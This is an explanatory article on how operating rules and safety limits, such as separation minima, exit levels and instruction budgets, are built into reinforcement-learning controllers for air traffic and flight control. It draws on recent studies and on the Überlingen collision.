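# Constrained reinforcement learning for aircraft control: how operating rules and safety limits are built into learned controllers

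## Learned aircraft control and the rules it must follow

Constrained reinforcement learning for aircraft control trains software to direct or fly aircraft within the rules of aviation. Reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a score for the results, and gradually learns to choose actions that score well. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning in Aviation Applications* (Razzaghi, Tabrizian and colleagues, 2022) lists uses ranging from ticket pricing to maintenance scheduling. In two uses, directing traffic from the ground and flying a single aircraft, the program controls where aircraft go. Saving fuel on many flights does not make up for putting two aircraft too close together. Aircraft must stay a set distance apart and within their structural limits, and whoever directs them must follow procedures that pilots and neighbouring controllers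 rely on.

### The two tasks today

An air traffic service divides airspace into blocks called sectors, and one team on the ground directs the traffic in each. Pepper, Keane and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*, describe how the London Area Control Centre merges its 32 basic sectors into between 5 and 15 larger ones, depending on demand. A single tactical controller normally runs each larger sector, often with a planning controller in support. The tactical controller issues clearances, which are instructions that an aircraft may or must follow. Pepper and colleagues list eleven kinds in common use in London, including flying a given heading, climbing or descending to a given level, changing speed, and contacting the next sector.

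Air traffic controllers resolve a conflict, which is a predicted breach of the minimum distance between aircraft if nothing changes, by changing an aircraft's heading, level or speed. *Conflict Solving*, an article in the online aviation safety library SKYbrary, describes the drawbacks they weigh when two aircraft are in conflict. A turn can solve nearly any conflict but usually lengthens the flight. A change of level gives a quickly visible result, but where two paths merge it has to be at least 2,000 feet, because the level 1,000 feet away is normally used by traffic going the other way. A change of speed doesn't alter the route or vertical profile, but it takes time to produce any separation, and the aircraft must stay close to its usual cruising speed.

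In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (January 2026), Carvell, Thomas and colleagues wrote that no system in operation automates air traffic controllers' decisions, and that existing tools predict flight paths and flag possible conflicts without suggesting what to do. Several of these researchers work for NATS, the main air traffic service in the UK. The closest system they knew of was ARGOS, a prototype under development at the European organisation Eurocontrol, which relies on heuristics rather than recent AI techniques and was not yet in service.

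In the United States, AI has since entered air traffic management, though it does not control aircraft directly. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, reports that in November the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) extended its SMART system to all 22 of its en route centres. SMART combines about 200 data streams to predict congestion, and FAA specialists use its output to make scheduling recommendations. Managers at each facility decide whether to adopt them, and controllers remain responsible for separation.

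A pilot or autopilot must adjust the stick, control surfaces or throttle many times a second to hold the required attitude, speed and path. Airline pilots do this by hand for part of a flight and leave the rest to an autopilot, while on many drones the autopilot does nearly all of it. Engineers usually derive the autopilot's formulas from a model of the aircraft and tune them before flight.

Neural networks have flown in real aircraft for more than twenty years. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (Emami, Castaldi and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme that NASA and Boeing ran from 1999 to 2009 on a modified F-15B fighter. In flights between 2006 and 2008, a network that kept learning in the air supplemented a conventional controller in tests that simulated structural damage and faulty control surfaces. The network improved pitch handling under simulated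 damage, but with simulated surface faults the results ranged from a slight improvement to occasional rolling oscillations, in which the pilot's own corrections added to the motion. This network corrected the output of a controller that engineers had designed, whereas in reinforcement learning the network can produce the command itself.

### How a policy learns

Researchers usually model both tasks as a Markov decision process (MDP). Ghosh, Laguna and colleagues (2020), in *A Deep Ensemble Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach for Air Traffic Control*, write it as a tuple of five parts, $\langle S, A, P, R, \gamma \rangle$. Suppose that two aircraft are heading for the same crossing point. The state, a member of $S$, gives their positions, headings, speeds and levels at one moment. The action, a member of $A$, is one of the available choices, such as slowing one aircraft by 20 knots.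 $P$ gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action. The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that nothing earlier than the present state affects those probabilities. The reward $R$ is a number the designer assigns to each step, such as minus 1 for every minute of delay and minus 100 whenever the two aircraft come too close. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones.

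A policy, written $\pi$, is the learned function that chooses an action from the observed situation. In current work it is usually a neural network. Training searches for the policy that maximises the expected discounted total of rewards:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The discount factor sets how much weight the policy gives to future penalties. At 0.99, the value that Ghosh and colleagues use, a penalty ten steps away keeps 90% of its weight and a penalty a hundred steps away keeps 37%. At 0.9, a penalty ten steps away keeps only 35%. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over everything that might happen, so a policy can score very well while failing badly in a rare case. The formula also doesn't forbid any outcome. A loss of separation, which is an actual breach of the minimum distance, only lowers the score. With the rewards in the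 example, and ignoring the discount, a policy that saves 101 minutes of delay but causes one loss of separation scores higher than a policy that does neither.

In practice, the policy also receives only part of the state. In the simulator that Pepper and colleagues built, a program acting as the controller receives the forecast wind but not the "true" wind that moves the aircraft. Human controllers similarly do not know exactly how heavy an aircraft is or how promptly its pilot will respond.

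An untrained policy chooses actions more or less at random and learns that an action is bad largely by taking it, so training for these tasks takes place mainly in simulation. Pepper and colleagues say that training requires many thousands of hours of simulated traffic. Their simulator runs at up to 200 times real speed, so 10,000 hours would take about two days at best. They also warn that when simulated aircraft always climb at exactly the predicted rate, many learning methods learn those exact trajectories and then perform poorly with real traffic. Their simulator therefore draws climb profiles and speeds from probability distributions that they fitted to recorded flights.

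Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a common method for improving the policy. After each batch of simulated experience, PPO makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely and the others less likely. Because a policy that changes a lot in one update often gets worse, PPO clips the calculation to remove any benefit from moving an action's probability more than a set percentage above or below its previous value (30% in the settings of Ghosh and colleagues). This clipping does not restrict what the aircraft may do.

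### Many aircraft at once

A sector usually holds several aircraft, and a clearance that solves one conflict can create another. Controlling the whole sector with a single decision soon becomes infeasible because there are too many combinations of actions. If each aircraft can slow down, hold its speed or speed up, ten aircraft have 59,049 possible joint actions and twenty have about 3.5 billion. Researchers therefore often use multi-agent reinforcement learning, treating each aircraft as a separate agent that makes its own choices.

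When several agents learn at once, each agent's environment keeps changing because the other agents are part of it. Razzaghi and colleagues call this non-stationarity, and it can make learning unstable. A common remedy is to train the agents together and let each act alone afterwards. Ghosh and colleagues train a single policy on the experience of all the aircraft and give each aircraft a copy. Each copy chooses actions based on its aircraft's surroundings, including the distance and relative speed of the nearest neighbours.

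Some aviation rules cannot be split into separate constraints for each agent. Separation involves two aircraft, so neither agent can guarantee it alone. A limit on how often the controller may give instructions applies to the whole sector, and an agent that observes only its neighbours cannot tell whether the sector has reached that limit.

### The layers that keep aircraft apart

A learned traffic controller would be one of several safeguards. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations aviation agency, divides these safeguards into three layers: strategic conflict management, separation provision and collision avoidance (*The Role of Collision Avoidance in Future ATM Systems*, 2003).

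Strategic management happens well before two aircraft meet, through route structures, schedules and standing procedures. It includes SMART, which, according to the FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), is meant to coordinate schedules and trajectories before departure. It also includes agreements between neighbouring sectors that fix where and at what level an aircraft passes from one to the other. An agreed exit level is a typical business rule, meaning an operating rule set by a regulator, a service provider or an operator.

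Air traffic controllers are responsible for keeping aircraft separated. In the basic course for NATS trainees that Carvell and colleagues describe, the separation minimum is 5 nautical miles laterally or 1,000 feet vertically. Instructors also teach trainees to ensure separation, which means that it will hold even if the controller gives no further instruction. A controller who clears an aircraft to climb through another's level, intending to stop it in time, has not ensured separation. If the controller instead clears it to climb only to 1,000 feet below the other aircraft, the two will pass safely even if the radio fails. A learned policy that kept every pair just outside the minimum through constant last-moment corrections would fail the course, because separation would depend on further instructions.

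Air traffic controllers can miss conflicts, so ground systems also include an automatic short-term conflict alert, which uses surveillance tracks to warn of an approaching breach of minimum separation. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, a European partnership for air traffic research, says such ground systems give up to two minutes' warning. The controller still has to assess the situation and act. Tuning the alert is hard because one sensitive enough to catch every real conflict also tends to go off in harmless situations.

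The last layer is the airborne collision avoidance system, which works independently of the ground systems and the autopilot, as EUROCONTROL's *Overview of ACAS II* (2014) explains. It first alerts the pilot to an aircraft that may become a threat and then, if necessary, issues a resolution advisory, which tells the pilot how to adjust the climb or descent. It is meant to prevent collisions and does not warn of a loss of separation. An ICAO letter of 2002 restates the guidance that the pilot should follow the advisory if it contradicts the air traffic controller. Once the pilot reports the manoeuvre, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports returning to the clearance.

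This arrangement affects a learned controller in two ways. The controller would have to recognise when an aircraft is following an advisory and stop instructing it, so whether it may instruct an aircraft would depend on the situation. Its designers also could not count the onboard collision avoidance system as part of their safety margin. ICAO's concept excludes collision avoidance when calculating whether separation provision meets its required level of safety, so a controller, human or learned, has to reach that level without the onboard system.

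### From speed changes to business rules

The policy that Ghosh and colleagues trained could change only an aircraft's speed, between a fixed minimum and maximum. In their closing discussion, they write that it will be important to add heading and altitude changes before deploying such a system. They suggest that constrained reinforcement learning could explicitly account for the "complex business rules" that govern those actions. They propose no method, but their reasoning is easy to reconstruct. Heading and altitude changes would give the policy more ways to resolve conflicts, but also more rules to break. A speed change leaves the aircraft on its planned route and at its planned level, where most procedures are already satisfied. A turn can carry it out of the sector, and a climb can put it at a level meant for opposite traffic or leave it too high to meet the agreed exit level.

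How can a rule be part of what the policy learns, and how would anyone know that it holds, including in traffic and weather that the simulator never produced? Regulators already face the second question with software that only gives advice. In October 2026, more than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA what standards SMART had to meet before it went nationwide. Ryan notes that the agency's announcement of the expansion did not address their questions about testing and training.

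Researchers enforce rules in four main ways. The first is to subtract a penalty from the reward for every breach. The second is to count breaches as a separate cost and maximise the reward while keeping the expected total cost below a set limit, which makes the problem a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). The third is to restrict which actions the policy can take, using either an action mask, which lists the actions currently forbidden, or a shield, which uses a model of the system to block or replace actions that could lead to a violation. The fourth is to leave the trained policy unchanged and pass its output through a safety filter, which changes a continuous command as little as possible to keep the aircraft within limits. Penalties and cost limits shape what the policy learns, but by themselves they do not stop a trained policy from breaking a rule in flight. Masks, shields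 and filters act on each decision, but they fail if the list or model they rely on is wrong.

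## Kinds of rules and how to write them as mathematics

Aviation rules differ in how much of a flight one must examine to detect a violation, and this determines what a policy has to observe and remember to comply. One command is enough to check a maximum turn, and one radar picture is enough to check the distance between two aircraft. Checking an agreed exit level or a minimum time between instructions requires the order of events, and checking a cap on the number of clearances requires a running total. Rules of precedence determine which rule applies when two conflict.

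### Limits on actions and limits on states

A limit on a single action restricts the command itself. Aziz and Wei (2026), in *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces*, trained a policy to advise on speed for small aircraft that can hover. Each advisory raises the speed by 5 knots, lowers it by 5 knots or leaves it alone, and the result has to stay between zero and the aircraft's maximum:

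$$\Delta v_t\in\{-5,0,5\},\qquad 0\le v_t+\Delta v_t\le v_{\max}$$

A limit on the size of a turn has the same form. In *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), one policy can turn an aircraft by up to 90 degrees in either direction, so $|\Delta\phi_t|\le 90^\circ$.

Some limits compare an action with the one before it. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (Beirami and Islam, 2026) restricts the throttle setting $u_t$ of a simulated F-16 fighter to between 0 and 1, and its safety mechanism also limits how much the setting can change from one tenth of a second to the next: $|u_t-u_{t-1}|\le s$. If the state includes the previous throttle setting, this is again a limit on a single action.

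A limit on the state restricts the situation, whatever command led to it. If $K$ is the set of permitted states, the rule is that $s_t\in K$ at every time $t$. For the separation minimum, with $d_{xy}$ as the horizontal distance in nautical miles and $d_z$ as the vertical distance in feet, this means

$$\max\left(\frac{d_{xy}}{5},\ \frac{d_z}{1000}\right)\ge 1$$

The formula takes the larger of the two terms because either distance alone is enough to keep two aircraft safely apart. For example, one aircraft may pass directly over another if 1,000 feet lie between them. Aziz and Wei consider only horizontal distance. They add an inner limit of 500 feet and count anything closer as a near mid-air collision.

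A sector boundary limits an aircraft's position. In the artificial sector that Carvell and colleagues use for action-stacking, the airways are 20 nautical miles wide, so an aircraft $d_c$ nautical miles from the centreline stays inside while $|d_c|\le 10$. The flight envelope, the range of speeds and loads that an aircraft can fly safely, gives inequalities such as $V_{\min}(s_t)\le V_t\le V_{\max}(s_t)$, whose bounds depend on weight, altitude and bank angle.

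A speed limit can apply to the commanded speed or to the aircraft's actual speed. Software can block any command outside the permitted range, so a limit on commanded speed holds exactly. Actual speed also depends on gusts, the engines and the pilot, so to keep it within limits, a designer has to predict the effect of each command.

### Keeping the minimum and ensuring separation

Suppose that two aircraft fly straight towards each other at the same level, each at 480 knots. Each covers 8 nautical miles a minute, so the gap shrinks by 16 miles a minute. At 15 miles apart they have three times the required distance, but only 10 miles remain before the breach:

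$$\frac{15-5}{16}=0.625\ \text{minutes}=37.5\ \text{seconds}$$

The present distance alone cannot distinguish this pair from two aircraft flying apart. Aziz and Wei instead count a conflict when the predicted time to loss of separation falls within a set look-ahead time, assuming that both aircraft keep their present course and speed. The result depends on the look-ahead time chosen; at 30 seconds, the head-on pair would not yet count as a conflict.

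Ensured separation is more demanding. Under the NATS standard that Carvell and colleagues describe, it has to hold not only without further instructions but also regardless of variations in the weather or in how quickly the pilot responds. Let $s_{t+k}(\varnothing,w)$ be the state $k$ steps ahead if the controller gives no further instruction and the uncertain influences take the values $w$. Separation is ensured if

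$$s_{t+k}(\varnothing,w)\in K\quad\text{for all } k\ge 0 \text{ and all } w\in W$$

The set $W$ contains the winds, response times and climb rates that the designer wants to cover. If it is too small, it gives false assurance, and if it is too large, hardly any clearance qualifies. In the action-stacking study, Carvell and colleagues project two aircraft forward over 150 nautical miles of flight and take the smallest predicted distance between them. This checks what happens if no further instructions are given, but for only one value of $w$. An agent can avoid losing separation and still fail to ensure it, as two agents repeatedly did in tests by NATS instructors.

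### States from which the rules can still be kept

Ensured separation concerns what happens if nobody acts. If somebody can act, they need enough time to do so. Suppose the controller resolves the head-on conflict by sending one aircraft down 1,000 feet at 2,000 feet a minute. The descent takes 30 seconds, during which the pair closes by 8 miles. If the descent began at once, the controller could wait until the aircraft were 13 miles apart. But if the radio call and the pilot's response take 15 seconds, the pair closes by another 4 miles, so the controller has to act by the time they are 17 miles apart. At 15 miles, nobody has broken a rule, but this descent can no longer prevent a breach. Sending one aircraft up and the other down would still work if both pilots responded within the same 15 seconds. Each aircraft would need to move only 500 feet, so the controller could wait until they were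 13 miles apart.

A state is viable if some sequence of actions from it keeps every rule. One can find the viable states by working backwards. Start with $V_0=K$, the states that break no rule now. Remove every state from which each available action might lead outside $V_0$ at the next step, and call the remainder $V_1$. Some states in $V_1$ may lead only to states that have just gone, so the procedure has to continue:

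$$V_{n+1}=\{s\in V_n:\ \text{some } a\in A(s)\ \text{keeps every possible next state in } V_n\}$$

When a round removes no more states, the remaining states are viable, meaning that each has at least one action that leads to another viable state whatever the wind or the pilot does. Methods that restrict a policy's actions often rely on an approximation of the set of viable states.

The same reasoning applies to an agreed exit level. An aircraft at 20,000 feet that must leave the sector at 30,000 feet needs five minutes to climb at 2,000 feet a minute, and covers 40 miles in that time at 480 knots. If it has only 30 miles to go, it will miss the level unless the controller sends it round in a circle to gain time. For their vertical tests, Carvell and colleagues directly give the policy the distance to the exit minus the distance needed to reach the exit level at 2,000 feet a minute.

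If separation is the only rule considered, every state with ensured separation is viable, because doing nothing is one of the available actions. Many viable states lack ensured separation because they are safe only if someone acts in time. Viability also depends on all the rules together, since an aircraft may be able to reach its exit level or avoid its neighbour, but not both.

### Rules about order and time

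Temporal logic extends ordinary logic with operators for time. The main ones are $\mathbf{G}$ (always), $\mathbf{F}$ (eventually), $\mathbf{X}$ (at the next step) and $\mathbf{U}$ (until). *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) gives a typical formula:

$$\varphi=\mathbf{F}\big(A\wedge\mathbf{X}(\mathbf{F}(B\wedge\mathbf{X}(\mathbf{F}(C))))\big)\wedge\mathbf{G}(\neg D)$$

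A rule for a flight could require the aircraft to pass waypoints A, B and C in that order and never enter danger area D.

An agreed exit level takes some care. Let $e$ mean that the aircraft is crossing the exit boundary and $l$ that it is at the agreed level. The formula $\mathbf{F}\,l$ is too weak, because the aircraft could reach the level and leave it again before the boundary. $\mathbf{G}(e\rightarrow l)$ closes that gap, but an aircraft that never left the sector would satisfy it. The rule needs both an exit and the right level there:

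$$\mathbf{F}\,e\ \wedge\ \mathbf{G}(e\rightarrow l)$$

For a minimum time between instructions, the operators need time limits. Carvell and colleagues discourage a second instruction within a minute of the first. Their simulator advances in steps of six seconds, so as a strict rule this would require nine steps without an instruction after each instruction $c$:

$$\mathbf{G}\big(c\rightarrow\mathbf{G}_{[1,9]}\,\neg c\big)$$

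Signal temporal logic applies the same operators to continuous quantities. Beirami and Islam require the simulated F-16 to stay within 5% of a target speed of 500 feet per second during the last 10 seconds of a 60-second run:

$$\mathbf{G}_{[50,60]}\left(\left|\frac{V_t-500}{500}\right|\le 0.05\right)$$

This logic also gives a signed margin, called robustness, which here is 0.05 minus the largest relative error in those 10 seconds. If the worst speed is 490, the error is 2% and the margin is 0.03. If the worst speed is 530, the margin is minus 0.01 and the aircraft has broken the rule. A controller with a higher average margin can still break the rule more often. In a moderately disturbed test with a 3% tolerance, one of their controllers averaged 0.021 but broke the rule in one of 20 runs, while another averaged 0.020 and never broke it.

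A policy that observes only position and speed cannot obey most rules of this kind. Two aircraft at the same point on the same heading need different instructions if only one of them has already passed waypoint A. The usual remedy is to translate the formula into an automaton, which moves between a few states as events happen. The waypoint rule needs only five states: waiting for A, waiting for B, waiting for C, finished, and failed because the aircraft entered D. The policy then receives both the aircraft's state and the automaton's state, so it learns on the product $S\times B$, where $S$ is the set of aircraft states and $B$ is the set of automaton states.

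The extra memory can be very small. For the spacing rule, Carvell and colleagues add the time since the last instruction, capped at 60 seconds because longer gaps make no difference. For a deadline, the extra memory must include a clock.

If a rule requires something to happen eventually but sets no deadline, there may be no best policy, a difficulty that Zeitler, Miller and colleagues (2024) analyse in *Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints*. Suppose that an aircraft earns a reward for every minute on one course but must eventually turn off it. Turning after 100 minutes earns more than turning after 99, and so on without end, but never turning breaks the rule. If the only rule is instead a limit on the state, and some policy can keep it with certainty, a best policy exists and needs no memory. Zeitler and colleagues prove that, even with an "eventually" rule, a policy can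 come as close to the best possible reward as one likes. It pursues the reward for a fixed number of steps, staying in states from which it can still satisfy the rule, and then switches to satisfying it. A deadline avoids the problem, because adding a clock to the state turns the rule into an ordinary limit that forbids any state where time is up and the required event has not happened.

Their experiments also measured how much reward is lost by enforcing such a rule. A simulated aircraft followed a leader and earned a reward for each step in which it used an experimental controller instead of a safe one. A policy trained only to keep its distance used the experimental controller 78% of the time but reached a required target region in 2% of episodes. When the target was built into the training, the policy succeeded in every episode, and use of the experimental controller fell to 53%. In a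 harder version, two aircraft had to share a target region without getting too close to each other. Success rose from 0 to 100%, and use of the experimental controller fell from 99% to 59%.

### Budgets over a period

A budget limits a total. Carvell and colleagues count a run as fully successful only if the policy issues fewer than 30 instructions per aircraft in half an hour, or 300 steps. If $c_t$ is 1 when an aircraft receives an instruction and 0 otherwise, the rule for that aircraft is

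$$\sum_{t=1}^{300}c_t<30$$

One study gives pilot and controller workload and the limited capacity of the radio frequency as reasons to restrict instructions. Policies don't limit their instructions by default. In the study, a policy trained without a penalty for frequent instructions issued an average of 113 per run to two aircraft.

A budget limits the total number of instructions, while a minimum interval limits how closely they can follow one another. The budget alone would allow 29 instructions in under three minutes. An interval of one minute prevents that, but would allow 30 instructions in the half hour. To stay within a budget, the policy needs the number of instructions remaining, because using one on a small correction may leave too few for later. The designer must also decide whether the limit applies to every flight or to the average, because an average of 20 could come from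 a mix of flights with 5 instructions and flights with 35.

If an aircraft has used up its budget of 29 instructions and then gets into a conflict that only another instruction can resolve, no action satisfies both the budget and the separation minimum. A human controller would issue the thirtieth instruction, but a learned controller needs a rule that gives separation priority over the budget.

### Precedence and the Überlingen collision

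On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo aircraft from Bergamo to Brussels were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was handling both, as well as a third aircraft approaching another airport. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the last minute before they collided.

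At 21:34:49 the controller began instructing the Tupolev to descend. The aircraft were about 8.5 nautical miles apart, and the minimum that night was 7 miles instead of the usual 5 because the radar was in a reduced mode. The controller could no longer ensure that they would stay 7 miles apart. Seven seconds later, the aircraft's collision avoidance systems issued coordinated resolution advisories for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's pilot descended. In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out the advisory to climb, but the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down, and the crew continued the descent. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the advisories, killing all 71 people on board.

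According to the BFU, the controller's instruction would still have prevented the collision if the onboard systems had not reacted. The advisories would normally have moved the aircraft apart if both crews had followed them. The danger arose because one crew followed the controller while the other followed its advisory. The onboard systems could reverse an advisory only once the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart vertically in the new direction, and these two were descending almost level with each other.

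The crews had no consistent rule for whether an advisory or an air traffic control instruction took precedence. The Tupolev's operating manual prohibited manoeuvres against an advisory, but it also listed following air traffic control instructions among the most important ways to avoid collisions. ICAO's procedures left pilots free to use their best judgement. FlightGlobal reported that the accident showed not all states gave their pilots the same advice.

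In October 2002 the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow resolution advisories regardless of contrary instructions from the ground. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1332/2011* put this into law in Europe. The current British text, the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, keeps the requirement except when following the advisory would endanger the aircraft. Without an advisory, the controller's instruction applies. Eurocontrol's *ACAS Bulletin 22* stresses this because some pilots had ignored instructions after merely seeing traffic on their display.

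Let $r$ mean that a resolution advisory is active, $j$ that following it would endanger the aircraft, and $f$ that the pilot follows it. Let $i$ mean that an instruction from the controller is in force and $o$ that the pilot obeys it. The order of precedence is then

$$\mathbf{G}\big((r\wedge\neg j)\rightarrow f\big)\ \wedge\ \mathbf{G}\big((i\wedge\neg r)\rightarrow o\big)$$

The controller's matching duty not to interfere lasts from the pilot's report of an advisory ($p$) to the report "clear of conflict" ($k$), with $c$ for any attempt to change the aircraft's path:

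$$\mathbf{G}\big(p\rightarrow(\neg c\ \mathbf{U}\ k)\big)$$

This duty begins only when the pilot reports the advisory. At Überlingen, the controller repeated the instruction to descend seven seconds after the advisories, before either crew had reported one. A learned controller that obeyed the formula perfectly could also have repeated it. The Boeing's crew reported 23 seconds after the advisory, but the controller did not take in the message. The BFU therefore recommended developing an automatic link to send advisories to the ground.

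The exception $j$ is harder to write down because it depends on the pilot's judgement. The UK CAA's *SERA.3201 General* adds that nothing in the rules relieves the pilot of the responsibility to take the action that will best avert a collision. Crews can also apply exceptions more broadly than intended. *SIB 2013-11R1* (2013), from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), warned that crews might read some manuals as permission to disregard an advisory because of what they could see outside. Learmount described another encounter in which a Boeing 767 crew climbed on a controller's instruction against an advisory to descend, while the other aircraft followed its advisory to climb. The two aircraft missed each other by 400 feet vertically and half a kilometre horizontally.

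### Rules nobody has written down

Some of what instructors expect is written only in general terms, without a number that a program could check. For example, the training objectives that Carvell and colleagues adapted for machines include issuing clearances "in a timely manner" and placing aircraft suitably for the next sector.

One way to fill the gap is to ask experts. The developers of Hawk, one of the two agents that the NATS instructors tested, drew its rules from extensive interviews, discussions with instructors and training materials. Hawk first applies rules for safety and conflicts, then rules that shorten the route and the time spent below cruising level. Experts can explain why a rule exists, which rule takes priority, and what to do in an emergency they have never experienced, but they may leave out things they do without thinking. When instructors assessed an early version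 of Hawk, they noted that it did not always take the bigger picture into account, and the developers then made it identify conflicts earlier. The experts apparently found it easier to recognise the weakness than to state the missing rule in advance.

The other way is to infer the rules from what controllers do. Tolstaya, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Optimal Planning for Air Traffic Control*, used three days of recorded arrivals at Seattle-Tacoma airport in January 2016. They applied inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from behaviour and looks for a reward or cost that would explain it. In their model, the cost of a path $\tau$ is its length plus an unknown penalty $J$ along the way, and cheaper paths are exponentially more likely:

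$$C(\tau)=\int\big(1+J(s(t))\big)\,\|\dot{s}(t)\|\,dt,\qquad P(\tau)\propto e^{-C(\tau)}$$

The method divides the airspace into small cells and gives each the same high starting penalty. For each recorded arrival, a planner computes the path with the lowest total penalty between the same endpoints. The method then raises the penalty in cells that only the planner's path used and lowers it in cells that only the real aircraft used. As this repeats, the planner's paths move towards the real arrival routes. A second penalty, for spacing, is positive only when two aircraft are too close both horizontally and vertically, as in the legal separation rule, but the method learns the two distances from the data.

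After training, the planned paths closely followed the recorded ones, apart from small oscillations in altitude. There is less evidence on spacing, mainly an example with five simultaneous landings. The model assumes constant speed, although real aircraft slow down to land. Tolstaya and colleagues say that the approach still needs to be tested in a high-fidelity simulator.

Recorded tracks have limits that a better aircraft model would not remove. A cell that no aircraft entered in three days keeps its high penalty, whether regulations forbid it or nobody needed it. Tracks alone therefore cannot show whether unused airspace is available, although Tolstaya and colleagues suggest that the learned costs may reveal such airspace for other autonomous traffic. If controllers habitually leave more than the minimum distance, the method learns the larger distance. As with any penalty, a planner can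 also accept a breach if the detour is long enough. The data contain positions but no instructions, so they cannot show whether a controller had ensured separation or corrected it at the last moment. Rules for rare events are the hardest to recover this way. Three days of ordinary arrivals are unlikely to include a resolution advisory that contradicts a controller, so the tracks would not show which one a pilot must follow.

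## Rules as penalties in the reward

The simplest way to put a rule into training is to subtract points whenever the policy breaks it. The designer chooses a measure $c_i$ of each kind of breach, gives it a weight $w_i$, and subtracts the result from the reward for the task itself:

$$R(s,a)=R_{\text{task}}(s,a)-\sum_i w_i\,c_i(s,a)$$

For the separation minimum, $c_i$ might be 1 at every step when two aircraft are too close and 0 otherwise. Nothing else about the training has to change, so any standard method, such as PPO, will work.

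### Two meanings of reward shaping

Aviation researchers often call this reward shaping, and they use the term loosely for any weighted sum of penalties and bonuses that steers a policy towards the behaviour they want. In the theory of reinforcement learning, the term also has a stricter meaning: adding hints that help a policy learn faster without changing which policy is best. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that hints of one particular form have this property. The designer gives every state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward at each step:

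$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

The potential could be minus the distance to the sector exit, so that an aircraft earns points by getting closer and loses them by moving away. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives a short derivation of why this is harmless. When one adds up the discounted rewards over a flight of $T$ steps, the potential of every intermediate state appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and the two cancel. If $G$ is the original total, the new one is

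$$G'=G+\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The starting state does not depend on the policy, and the term for the last state vanishes as the flight gets longer, provided that $\Phi$ is bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1. If flights end, the designer has to set the potential to zero in every final state, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. Every policy's score then shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. An aircraft also can't raise its score by flying in circles, although some steps around the circle may earn points, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

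A penalty for breaking a rule does not work as potential-based shaping. Suppose that the potential is minus 1,000 while two aircraft are within 5 miles of each other and zero otherwise, with a discount factor of 0.99. The controller loses 990 points when the breach begins. It gains 1,000 points if the breach ends one step later, which the discount reduces to 990, so the two cancel. To change the best policy, a penalty has to lower the scores of policies that break the rule relative to the others. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) warns that an arbitrary added reward can alter the best policy. A rule penalty is meant to alter it, so the theorem's guarantee that the best policy stays the same does not apply. The penalty's weight determines which policy is best, including how often that policy breaks the rule.

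### The price of a breach

The reward that Ghosh and colleagues used in 2020 for their speed-control policy consists entirely of penalties. For one aircraft at one step, it is

$$r_t=-1000\,I^{\text{sep}}_t-100\,I^{\text{cong}}_t-\max(0,\tilde d_t-d_t)-F(v_t-v_0)$$

$I^{\text{sep}}_t$ is 1 if the nearest aircraft is less than 10 km away (about 5.4 nautical miles), and $I^{\text{cong}}_t$ is 1 if too many aircraft are within 300 km. The third term is the number of kilometres by which the aircraft is behind schedule. The last term is a fuel penalty that grows with the square of the deviation from the aircraft's best speed.

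These weights imply an exchange rate between separation and delay. An aircraft 50 km behind schedule, which is less than four minutes of flying at 800 km/h, loses 50 points per four-minute step. After 20 steps, or 80 minutes, it has lost 1,000 points, the same as for a single step too close to another aircraft (ignoring the discount). If the aircraft can avoid one step of lost separation only by staying 50 km behind schedule for more than 80 minutes, it scores better by losing separation. Ghosh and colleagues state the weights without discussing this rate.

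They took the schedules of 1,668 flights from one day over southern Europe and randomly shifted the departures by up to 30 minutes either way to create 1,000 training scenarios and 30 test scenarios. Their final system was an ensemble in which a neural network chose between two policies for each aircraft at each step. One policy compares the situation with stored examples, and the other is itself a neural network. At a medium fuel cost, which they consider the most realistic, the ensemble improved the average reward by 12.1% over flying at the scheduled speeds. A simple search that picked the best immediate speed change for each aircraft improved it by 8.9%. At a high fuel cost, the simple search gained 5.5% and the ensemble about 3.6%.

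All of these results are total rewards, so they don't show whether the 12.1% improvement came from fewer losses of separation, less delay or lower fuel use. Ghosh and colleagues also ran a test using only a conflict penalty, where the ensemble beat an earlier learning method by 17%, but this is also a difference in score, not in the number of breaches.

The separation term also depends only on the aircraft's positions at each four-minute step. Two aircraft flying head-on at 480 knots each close by about 119 km between steps and are within 10 km of each other for only about 40 seconds. If the timing is random, a step falls within those 40 seconds about one time in six. Ghosh and colleagues describe no check between steps, so most such encounters could go unpenalised in training and uncounted in testing.

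### Teaching a policy to say less

In their January 2026 action-stacking study, Carvell and colleagues count instructions and losses of separation separately. Their policy steers two airliners at the same level through the artificial sector. Its five actions are to turn either aircraft 10 degrees left or right, or to do nothing.

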